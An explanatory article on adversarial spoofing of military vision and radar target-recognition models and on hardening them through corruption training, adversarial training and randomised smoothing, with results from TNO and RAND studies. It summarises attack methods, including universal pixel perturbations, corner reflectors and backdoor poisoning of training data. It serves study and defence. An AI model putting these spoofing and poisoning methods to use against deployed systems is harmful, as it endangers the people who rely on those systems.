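# Adversarial spoofing of military vision models, and training on corrupted images to harden them

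## Military vision models and the ways their images go wrong

Military vision models are machine-learning systems that find and name vehicles, aircraft and people in images from drones, satellites and radar. Armed forces use them because their sensors collect far more imagery than analysts can watch. The best-known programme, the US Defense Department's Project Maven, started with drone video. An opponent can spoof such a model by altering the image, or the object in it, so that the model misses a tank or reports one that is not there. The models also fail without an opponent, when dust covers a lens, part of a sensor stops working or fog comes in. One common remedy is to train them on images that engineers have deliberately damaged. How much this helps depends on the type of failure, and the failures arise at different points in the system.

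### One frame, from sensor to decision

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes a small system of this kind, built at the Dutch research institute TNO to find military vehicles in video. Each frame starts as a grid of brightness values from a camera, which software converts into the form the model accepts. TNO's input images were 800 by 800 pixels. Each contained three copies of the grey image because the model, an open-source detector named YOLOv3, takes separate red, green and blue channels.

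A classifier takes a whole image and returns a single label, such as "T-72", while a detector draws boxes around objects. Each box comes with coordinates, an objectness score (the probability that the box holds any object at all) and a probability for each class (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*). The confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class probability, so 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "tank" give 0.72. A detector can produce thousands of boxes for one image, many of them around the same object. Software deletes the less confident of any two boxes that overlap heavily, then drops every box that scores below a threshold, often 0.5.

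An attacker can therefore hide the tank by lowering the model's confidence from 0.72 to 0.49, without making it output "bush". Confidence is unreliable even in ordinary use. Zouzou and colleagues note that it often overstates or understates the real uncertainty.

In video, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames by predicting each object's next position from its last position and speed, then matching new boxes to the predictions. This lets it keep following an object despite some missed detections. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND estimated in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that an attack that succeeds on 99% of frames still leaves one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough to follow a moving vehicle. But that interval is an average. Neighbouring frames look alike, so misses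 probably come in runs, and a long run can end the track.

False boxes degrade a tracker's performance more than missing ones do. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) perturbed only the detector's input in a driving simulator, causing the detector to produce many small false boxes. The trackers' HOTA scores, which measure both how well they find objects and how consistently they identify them, fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3, and to 25–27% with its successor, YOLOv4. The scenes were civilian and both detectors are several years old, but the trackers' design, which combines a detector with prediction and matching, is common.

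A person usually makes the final check. In RAND's scenario, analysts can look at only a small share of the imagery, so the model screens it first and people confirm what it reports. Misses are therefore much harder to catch than false alarms, because a reviewer can spend some time checking a false alarm and reject it, but nobody is alerted to a tank the model misses. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, recommends keeping people in or on the loop because they can recognise an attack. They can do so only in the frames they look at.

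### How mAP scores a detector

Most detector results use mean average precision, or mAP, which depends on which predicted boxes count as correct. A predicted box usually counts if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. This leaves little room for error on small, distant vehicles. If both boxes are 10 pixels square, a sideways slip of 3 pixels gives 70/130, or 0.54, and passes, but a slip of 4 pixels gives 60/140, or 0.43, and the detection counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

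If a test set contains four tanks and the detector returns five boxes, the evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence. At each box down the list, the evaluator calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the four tanks found so far).

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
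| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, where the precision at each level of recall is the highest achieved at that level or above. This precision is 1.00 for the first half of the tanks, 0.75 for the third quarter and 0 for the tank the detector never found, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. If the same detector scores 0.81 on trucks, its mean average precision (mAP) over the two classes is 0.75. mAP@50 uses an overlap threshold of 0.5, while the stricter mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

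A fall in mAP can come from missed targets or from false alarms, and the score alone does not show which. If an attack removes the two most confident boxes from the table, the detector misses two more tanks and average precision drops to 0.13. If it leaves all five boxes alone but adds six false ones with higher scores, average precision drops to 0.23, even though the detector still finds as many tanks as before.

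### What the sensors record

Two of the three sensors that recur in the research are visible-light and mid-wave infrared cameras. A visible-light camera records reflected light, including colour and fine texture, and is of little use in the dark. A mid-wave infrared camera records radiation at wavelengths of roughly 3 to 5 micrometres, much of it heat from engines, exhausts and warm metal. It works at night, but colours that differ to the eye may look the same in its images. TNO took both kinds of image from a public collection recorded by the US Army's night-vision directorate and distributed by DSIAC, a US defence information centre. The collection shows nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across so that the cameras recorded every side.

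In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving antenna sends out pulses and collects the echoes from different angles, and signal processing combines them into an image, as Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*. Each pixel holds the strength of the echo and its phase, which encodes timing. Users can discard the phase and keep a greyscale image of echo strength. SAR works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and it also works through cloud. Vehicles tend to show up bright because smooth surfaces and right angles reflect radar well. But the images are noisy and distorted even in normal operation, and an analyst may need months of training to read them.

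The standard SAR test set, MSTAR, dates from 1995 and 1996 and consists largely of crops with one military vehicle in the centre. Classifiers have passed 99% accuracy on it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find the same vehicles in wider scenes, it reached an mAP of only 0.57. The two scores measure different things, but finding a vehicle is clearly harder. The 99% figure may also overstate the classifiers' ability. Ramirez and colleagues, who tuned a combined vision and language model on MSTAR, warn that the pictures come from two separate sites, which may skew results. A model could score well partly by recognising the ground around the vehicle.

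### Three causes of failure

Corruption is image damage that nobody optimised against the model, such as noise, blur, dead pixels, glare or fog. It often occurs without an opponent's involvement. An opponent can also cause it with a smoke screen or a bright light aimed at the lens, which requires only control of the air or light between sensor and target, not knowledge of the model.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the model err. In 2013 and 2014, researchers worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks. The TNO group limited the change in any pixel to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. To apply the change, an attacker needs access to the camera or its output stream. Van Lier and colleagues list a compromised software update, the supply chain and physical access during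 maintenance as ways to get it. They rate the chance of success as generally low and the consequences as potentially severe.

Other specialists are more dismissive. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, also from TNO, call injecting noise into military imagery unrealistic because strict security protects both data and cameras. Zhang and colleagues add that an intruder who had got that far could launch more destructive attacks. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks. These claims rest on expert judgement rather than a count of break-ins. The argument from Zhang and colleagues also has a weakness, which their RAND report partly concedes. The owner of a video feed would notice at once if it went dead, but might not notice if only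 the tanks failed to register.

The third cause is a changed object. The opponent paints, covers or imitates something in the scene, and the sensor records it faithfully. This requires control of the object or its surroundings, but no network access. Adversarial patches and decoys are both examples. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that hide a real object from those that make a false one appear. The second kind can help the opponent even when reviewers catch every fake, because each one takes time to review. Ordinary camouflage nets and inflatable tanks also change the object, though nobody optimized them against a model, and they may fool people as well.

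An opponent who works in the physical world gives up control of everything between the object and the model. Either the side using the model controls the distance, viewing angle, light and camera quality, or nobody does.

The change must also suit the sensor. To fool SAR, an opponent has to alter the radar energy that returns to the antenna, so a printed pattern is unsuitable. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, can do this even when small. One a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to the vehicles in their SAR scenes, the detector's mAP fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors in them, mAP on the vehicles recovered to 0.56. The team did not then adapt the reflectors to the retrained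 detector.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have full access to its weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. Black-box attackers have no inside knowledge. Some send the model trial images and adjust the attack according to its outputs, typically using fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, but an army is unlikely to let an enemy query its model. A transfer attack avoids this problem because the attacker trains a substitute model, computes the attack on the substitute and then uses it on the real one.

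Zhang and colleagues measured how much it helps to keep a model's training data and design secret, using a small classifier that labelled 73% of everyday photographs correctly. A white-box attack cut its accuracy to 8%. A transfer attack by someone who had to collect their own training images and guessed the model's design wrongly cut it to 18%. Attackers who knew either the training data or the design, but not both, cut it to 15 or 16%. When the researchers blurred the substitute model's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Secrecy therefore preserved about ten percentage points of accuracy. The network was simple and undefended, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case.

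A secret model can also be exposed if a drone carrying it is downed. Van Lier and colleagues list reverse engineering of hardware as one route to a white-box attack.

In a defence-aware attack, which most of the literature calls "adaptive", the attacker knows how the model is protected and computes the attack to beat that protection. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences against patches and found that defence-aware attacks could substantially bypass them. NIST describes a long pattern in which researchers publish a defence after testing it on weak attacks, and a stronger attack then breaks it. A good score against attackers who did not know about the defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence will keep working.

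### Corruption training and data poisoning

In corruption training, the defender degrades training images on purpose but keeps their correct labels. A blurred T-72 is still labelled "T-72", so the model learns to give the same answer for the blurred image as for the clean one. Mild forms are routine. Van Lier and colleagues, for example, added random noise to some of their training images and varied the brightness and contrast of others. Adversarial training also keeps the correct labels, but it alters the images using attacks that are recomputed against the model as it learns.

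In data poisoning, an enemy plants harmful examples in the training set. Some attackers change the labels, while others keep the labels correct and alter the images too subtly for a person checking them to notice, so correct labels do not prove that the data are safe. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular patch, which the enemy can later attach to a real vehicle. Hardening a model can also involve training it on altered images, but the defender chooses those changes to make the model more reliable.

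Military developers often start from public datasets and ready-made models, so backdoors are a real risk. Liezenga and colleagues tested one on detectors of military and civilian vehicles by stamping a patch on training images and relabelling the objects in them as military trucks. The attack's highest success rate was 52%, which required poisoning 40% of the images. At that level, the model's F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94% to under 72%, and a developer would probably notice. The dataset had only 1,456 images, so these results are preliminary. Training on corrupted images does not remove planted examples, so a defender has to find them in the data.

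### What makes an environment contested

An environment is contested when an opponent can interfere with the sensors, the links or the scene itself. Smoke blocks some wavelengths more than others. A laser can dazzle a camera by swamping part of the image with light. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its analysts, leaving the onboard model to operate without human review. A transmitter can add noise or false echoes to a SAR image, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this could fool people as well as models.

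Alhajjar observes that armies most want to send machines where the danger to soldiers is greatest, and that the enemy has the most control over the surroundings there. The enemy also has the time and ability to prepare attacks in these places. They also tend to differ from the places where developers gathered their training images, so models face distribution shift in addition to any attack.

The opponent adapts, and the defender can too. Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to the radar war of the 1940s, when each side soon countered the other's countermeasures. They expect a fix for a model under attack to take days to weeks to develop and hours to send out as a software update. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on spot checks, statistical alerts and luck.

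## What theory says about small perturbations and noise

Theory only weakly supports the idea that a detector hardened against random noise will also resist a computed perturbation, even though both alter pixels. An image has so many pixels that a computed change affects the detector's output far more than a random change of the same size.

### The linear argument

The simplest case is a model that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight w and adds up the results to get a score for "tank". Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation bound. An attacker who knows the weights lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Every change then lowers the score, and the total shift is

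ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Noise that raises or lowers each pixel by ε at random mostly cancels out. Its typical shift is about

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

An 800-by-800 grey image, the size TNO used, has 640,000 pixels. If the weights all have the same size w, the attacker shifts the score by 640,000εw and the noise shifts it by about 800εw, a ratio of 800. To match an attack at 8/255, the noise would have to change each pixel by 25 times the whole brightness range. Equal weights give the attacker the largest ratio. It falls to about 640 if the weights follow a bell curve, and to 10 if the model uses only 100 of the pixels.

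Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why neural networks are so easy to fool, which earlier explanations had blamed on the networks' extreme nonlinearity. They pointed out that engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, its gradient (the slope of the training loss with respect to each pixel) plays the role of a linear model's weights. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign should then be enough to fool it. On small images of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, this one-step attack made a network misclassify 89.4% of them.

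Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on noise would help. Networks trained on random noise of the same size as the attack still erred on 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacks, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training cut the error rate to 17.9%. They explain that random noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, so most noisy training images are no harder for the model than clean ones. The one-step attack is weak by later standards, so the 17.9% figure makes adversarial training look more effective than it is, but a stronger attack could only increase the noise-trained networks' error rates. The random-noise control in TNO's study of infrared vehicle images is also consistent with this argument.

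Networks are not linear, even over short distances. Many consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of them. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The finding rules out exact linearity, but the attack only requires successive pieces to slope in roughly the same direction.

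A proof from 2026 gives conditions under which they do. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights and two possible labels. The sign of the score decides the label. They proved three things that hold with high probability:

- The score starts no further than some constant a from zero.
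- Its slope at the image is at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by no more than C/3.

Moving 2a/C down the slope therefore lowers a positive score by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. (A negative score works the same way in reverse.)

The length of a change here means the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Daniely and Mehalel show that, for an image of n pixels, the length needed is of the order of the image's own length divided by √n. An 800 by 800 image with a typical brightness of 0.5 has a length of 400, so the change needed is around 0.5 times a constant that depends on the network. If that constant were 1, the average change per pixel would be under a fifth of one step on a camera's 256-step brightness scale. The theorem shows that a network can be fragile without any flaw in its training data. However, it covers only untrained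 networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth internal functions, which excludes ReLU, the most common kind, so it doesn't show that trained detectors are this fragile.

### Errors in noise and the distance to the boundary

The linear argument compares an attack with noise of the same size. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied how a model's error rate in much stronger noise relates to the distance to its nearest adversarial error. They used Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve to each pixel. The noise level σ is the curve's standard deviation, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1.

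Suppose the boundary between "tank" and "not tank" is flat near an image and lies at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The noise therefore causes an error whenever this single random number exceeds d, which gives

d = σ × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in noise)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At a noise level of 0.1, a model that is right 99% of the time has its boundary at 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary only to 0.31. Even one error in a million puts it at just 0.48.

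These distances are tiny compared with the noise. In an 800 by 800 image, noise at level 0.1 has a length of about 80. A model can withstand 99.9% of such random changes and still fail on a deliberately chosen one of length 0.31, which is a tenth of a brightness step per pixel if spread evenly.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on everyday photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. In one example, noise at level 0.08 turned a panda into a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time, which by the formula implies a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary. The attack found it at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the error rate for one label can badly overstate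 the safety margin.

Part of the relation holds for any model. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a model errs on a share μ of noisy images, at least half of the noisy images lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best the defender can do. This guarantee covers only the noisy images; the clean image at the centre can be further from an error, and only experiments can show how far.

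For corruption training, the formula predicts a small gain. Training on noise lowers the error rate in noise, which pushes the boundary outwards, but each further tenfold cut in errors adds less distance. Errors in noise are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a network on small photographs with noise at level 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images, but only 77.5% on new ones. Training on stronger noise moves the boundary further for the same accuracy, though it also hides more of the picture. An attacker who may change every pixel of an 800 by 800 image by 8/255 can move it a total distance of 25.1. With noise at level 0.4, a flat boundary that far away would be 63 standard deviations from the image, and the error rate would be far too small to measure.

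The formula also covers only Gaussian noise, and training on one corruption can weaken a model against another. In the same team's tests, a network trained on noise at level 0.1 was 19% accurate under severe loss of contrast, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

The flat-boundary assumption fails most clearly for adversarially trained models. On small photographs, the boundary of such a model was further away than its errors in noise implied. An adversarially trained model for handwritten digits departed even further from the assumption. It resisted small perturbations but correctly classified only 78% of images with Gaussian noise, against 97% for an ordinary model. When the noise set random pixels to extreme values, it classified 28% correctly, against 81% for the ordinary model. Ford and colleagues explain that the model had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white,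 which suits digits and removes small changes. A model that resists small perturbations can therefore still perform poorly in noise.

A poor result in noise is a useful warning that a defence may fail against stronger attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing a defence in noise takes much less work than designing a new attack on it.

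### More pixels, easier attacks

Better sensors produce larger images, and in the linear argument the attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to a range of sizes and attacked many networks at each size. Attacks on larger images needed a smaller average change per pixel. Forcing one particular wrong label required only a slightly larger change than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as images grew. An opponent may therefore find it only slightly harder to get a tank labelled as a truck than to get it mislabelled as anything.

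The cause is less clear. According to theorems published from 2018 onward, adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. The theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every point of a region that fills less than half the space lies close to the region's edge. They assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorems do not apply. Attacks still get easier, and the researchers leave open whether the data or the network design is the cause.

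Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the networks themselves. They adjusted random static until a network was 90% sure that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the results varied in. For small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the network's "cat" region extended in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, including images of dogs.

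Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, and whatever makes a network robust could also shrink its regions. But it suggests a limit to corruption training, which adds only images close to real ones and so does little to teach a model not to classify static as a tank.

### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can give a guarantee if the defender also uses it when the model is running. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one as follows:

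1. Use corruption training with Gaussian noise at level σ to prepare the classifier.
2. When a new image arrives, make many copies and add fresh noise at the same level to each.
3. Classify every copy and count the votes. The label with the most votes is the answer.
4. From the count, calculate a cautious lower limit p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
5. If p is above one half, certify that no change to the image shorter than R can alter the answer, where R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

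At a noise level of 0.25 and 99% agreement, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The formula matches the one for a flat boundary because that is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues proved that, among all classifiers with 99% agreement on the original image, agreement falls fastest as the image moves when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. In that case, agreement falls from 99% to 87% after a change of length 0.3 and to 50% at 0.58, and every other such classifier does at least as well.

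The guarantee therefore depends only on the agreement, the noise level and the length of the change, not on the model's design, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes smoothing as a speed limit, because the agreement, converted into standard deviations, cannot change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote count alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

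That radius is small for large images. A change of 8/255 to every pixel of an 800 by 800 image has a length of 25.1, about 43 times the certified 0.58. The certificate would cover changes of 8/255 to only about 340 of the 640,000 pixels. An uncertified image may still resist attack, but the defender has no guarantee that it will. The certificate also does not cover a typical adversarial patch. Changing each pixel in a 50 by 50 patch by half the brightness range produces a change of length 25.

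More noise would increase the radius but would also hide the object. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on everyday photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

| Noise level | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified, by radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3 |

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because the viewer can average neighbouring pixels, but averaging helps less with small targets. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 4σ. Certifying a radius of 25.1 would therefore need a noise level σ of about 6.3, several times the whole brightness range. Averaging blocks of 13 by 13 pixels would reduce the noise to about 0.5, but it would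 also shrink a vehicle 40 pixels wide to 3 pixels.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds in 2019. Faster hardware has cut that time, but video would still require repeating the whole procedure many times a second. Using only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and produced a label without a certificate. At that setting, the method declined to answer for 12% of images, and an attacker can try to force more refusals. A surveillance system should therefore send refused images to a person rather than treat them as "no tank". The certificate also covers only a single label for a whole image, so certifying a detector's boxes requires further theory. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

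### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training aims at the worst change directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. S is the set of allowed changes δ, such as those that alter no pixel by more than 8/255, and E is the average over all images. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Corruption training keeps the outer minimum but replaces the inner maximum with an average over random changes, almost none of which resemble the worst one when the image is large.

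If training made the loss small for every change in S, no attack within S could succeed. But nobody can calculate the maximum loss over S for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. For each of a handful of images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at different changes but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This supports robustness experimentally but doesn't provide the kind of proof that smoothing offers.

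Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as much. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust models need to be much larger, because a boundary that stays far from every training image has a more complicated shape. That size is a problem for a model that has to run on a small drone. The objective also covers only the changes in S, so a model trained against faint changes to the whole frame has had no training against a patch or a decoy.

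### The cost in clean performance

Adversarial training usually makes models somewhat worse on clean images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple case in which this is unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong clue to its class, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak ones. In a rough military analogy, the strong clue is a vehicle's outline and the weak ones are thousands of faint texture details.

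Suppose a model can use one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. One weak clue is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each clue by 0.06 can swap these two averages, which makes the same method wrong 99.9% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setup, any model with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited training data.

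The same example shows why training on noise would not solve the problem. Random shifts of 0.06 move the average of the weak clues by only about 0.0006, so training on them would not teach the model to stop using those clues. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites later work by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that real images also contain features that predict the class well but become unreliable under small perturbations.

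Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not resemble this example. In four standard image collections, they measured how far each image was from the nearest one of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. Apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, the gap was at least three times the usual perturbation bound. They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. It picks the class with the nearest possible image. This works because a change smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from any other.

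The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it, since nobody has a list of every possible image of a tank. The measured gaps are also an easy condition to meet, because two photographs of different scenes will almost always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel, if only from sensor noise. Yang and colleagues measured digits and everyday photographs, and images of two similar tanks seen from several kilometres away may differ much less.

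They also argue, more practically, that current training methods generalise badly. On one collection of small photographs, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack but only 44% of new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on images of house numbers. On the small photographs, it raised clean accuracy by about two points but barely changed accuracy under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

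Theory from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model's flexibility also matters. Linear models do face a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and Javanmard and colleagues worked out its exact size in 2020, according to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025). *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the finding to a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Except in one special case, adversarial training lowers these models' clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

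Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, considered the opposite extreme, a classifier that can take any shape. They compared its boundary after adversarial training with the best possible boundary for clean images. If ε is the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart when the best boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε apart when it has corners. The loss of accuracy on clean images therefore disappears as ε shrinks, which supports the view that the trade-off comes from models that are too simple.

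This is less reassuring for large images. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The version of the theorem for limited data requires at least (1/ε)^(1.5n) training images, where n is the number of pixels. For an 800 by 800 image and a bound ε of 8/255, the required number has more than a million digits. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, so the true requirement must be much lower, but Morris and colleagues do not estimate it.

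## Computer experiments with pixel-level perturbations

Most of the theory concerns simplified models and everyday photographs. Van Lier and colleagues at TNO ran the most direct test on military vehicles, using the US Army's recordings. A change of at most 8/255 per pixel made their YOLOv3 detector miss nearly every vehicle at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The attack used a universal perturbation, a single pattern that covers the whole frame and works on every frame. This suits video because an attacker can prepare the pattern in advance and add it to each new frame.

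### The TNO study

The team first trained the detector on the vehicles and froze its weights. They then started with a random pattern n and updated it many times by the rule

n ← clip( n − α × sign(slope of L(x + n, "no objects")), −ε, ε )

Here x is a frame and L is the detector's loss, computed as if the correct answer were an empty list of boxes. The step size α is small, and "clip" cuts back any pixel that has passed the bound ε. This version of projected gradient descent lowers the loss for the empty list, whereas the method usually raises the loss for the correct answer. The team made 24 passes through the training frames.

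For the mid-wave infrared camera in daytime, van Lier and colleagues measured how the damage grows with the bound:

| Perturbation bound | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 7/255 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

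At 4/255, mAP fell by a third, but the detector still found 72% of the vehicles and raised fewer false alarms than before. The measures can diverge because precision and recall are measured at a single confidence threshold, while mAP covers all thresholds. A user of this detector might not have noticed the 4/255 attack. The 5/255 pattern hid more vehicles than the stronger 6/255 one. The team apparently computed one pattern per bound, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

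The other experiments used 8/255 because patterns became easier to see from 9/255 upwards. At 30 frames per second, a recall of 4% still gives about 1.2 correct boxes per second on average, more than RAND considered enough to follow a moving vehicle. But with a precision of 9%, about ten false boxes accompany each correct one, which makes tracking much harder.

To check that the pattern itself reduced accuracy, the team computed one on footage from 1,500 metres and tested it at the seven other distances. Mean mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. With random noise of the same bound, mean mAP stayed at 0.55. With the pattern's pixels shuffled, which keeps their values, it was 0.46. The shuffled pattern may do more harm than the noise because it is stronger. The update rule tends to push pixels to the limits of ±8/255, while the noise spreads evenly between those limits. If every pixel had reached a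 limit, the shuffled pattern would be 1.7 times as strong as the noise.

The detector had some corruption training, with Gaussian noise added to 5% of its training images. If the reported variance uses the usual 256-step brightness scale, that noise had a standard deviation of about 4 steps, close to the random control's 4.6. The detector coped well with the random control, but the computed pattern still defeated it. The team did not train a second detector without noise, so the study can't show whether the noise training helped.

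The team computed the pattern using only a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a civilian SUV, but it also worked on the other seven vehicles. In daytime infrared, mean mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02, and the T-72 tank's score fell from 0.79 to 0.00. In night-time infrared the mean fell from 0.63 to 0.08, and in visible light from 0.70 to 0.19. The attack was least reliable in visible light, where the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, kept an mAP of 0.41, down from 0.92.

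Patterns carried over poorly from one camera or time of day to another. The table shows the mean reduction in mAP for each combination.

| Pattern computed on | Used on infrared, day | Used on infrared, night | Used on visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each set of recordings had its own YOLOv3, trained separately from the same starting weights. Applying a pattern from one set to another therefore changed both the images and the model's weights, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. In practice, obtaining the model for one camera is not enough to fool the others, but an attacker who obtains all three models can compute a pattern for each.

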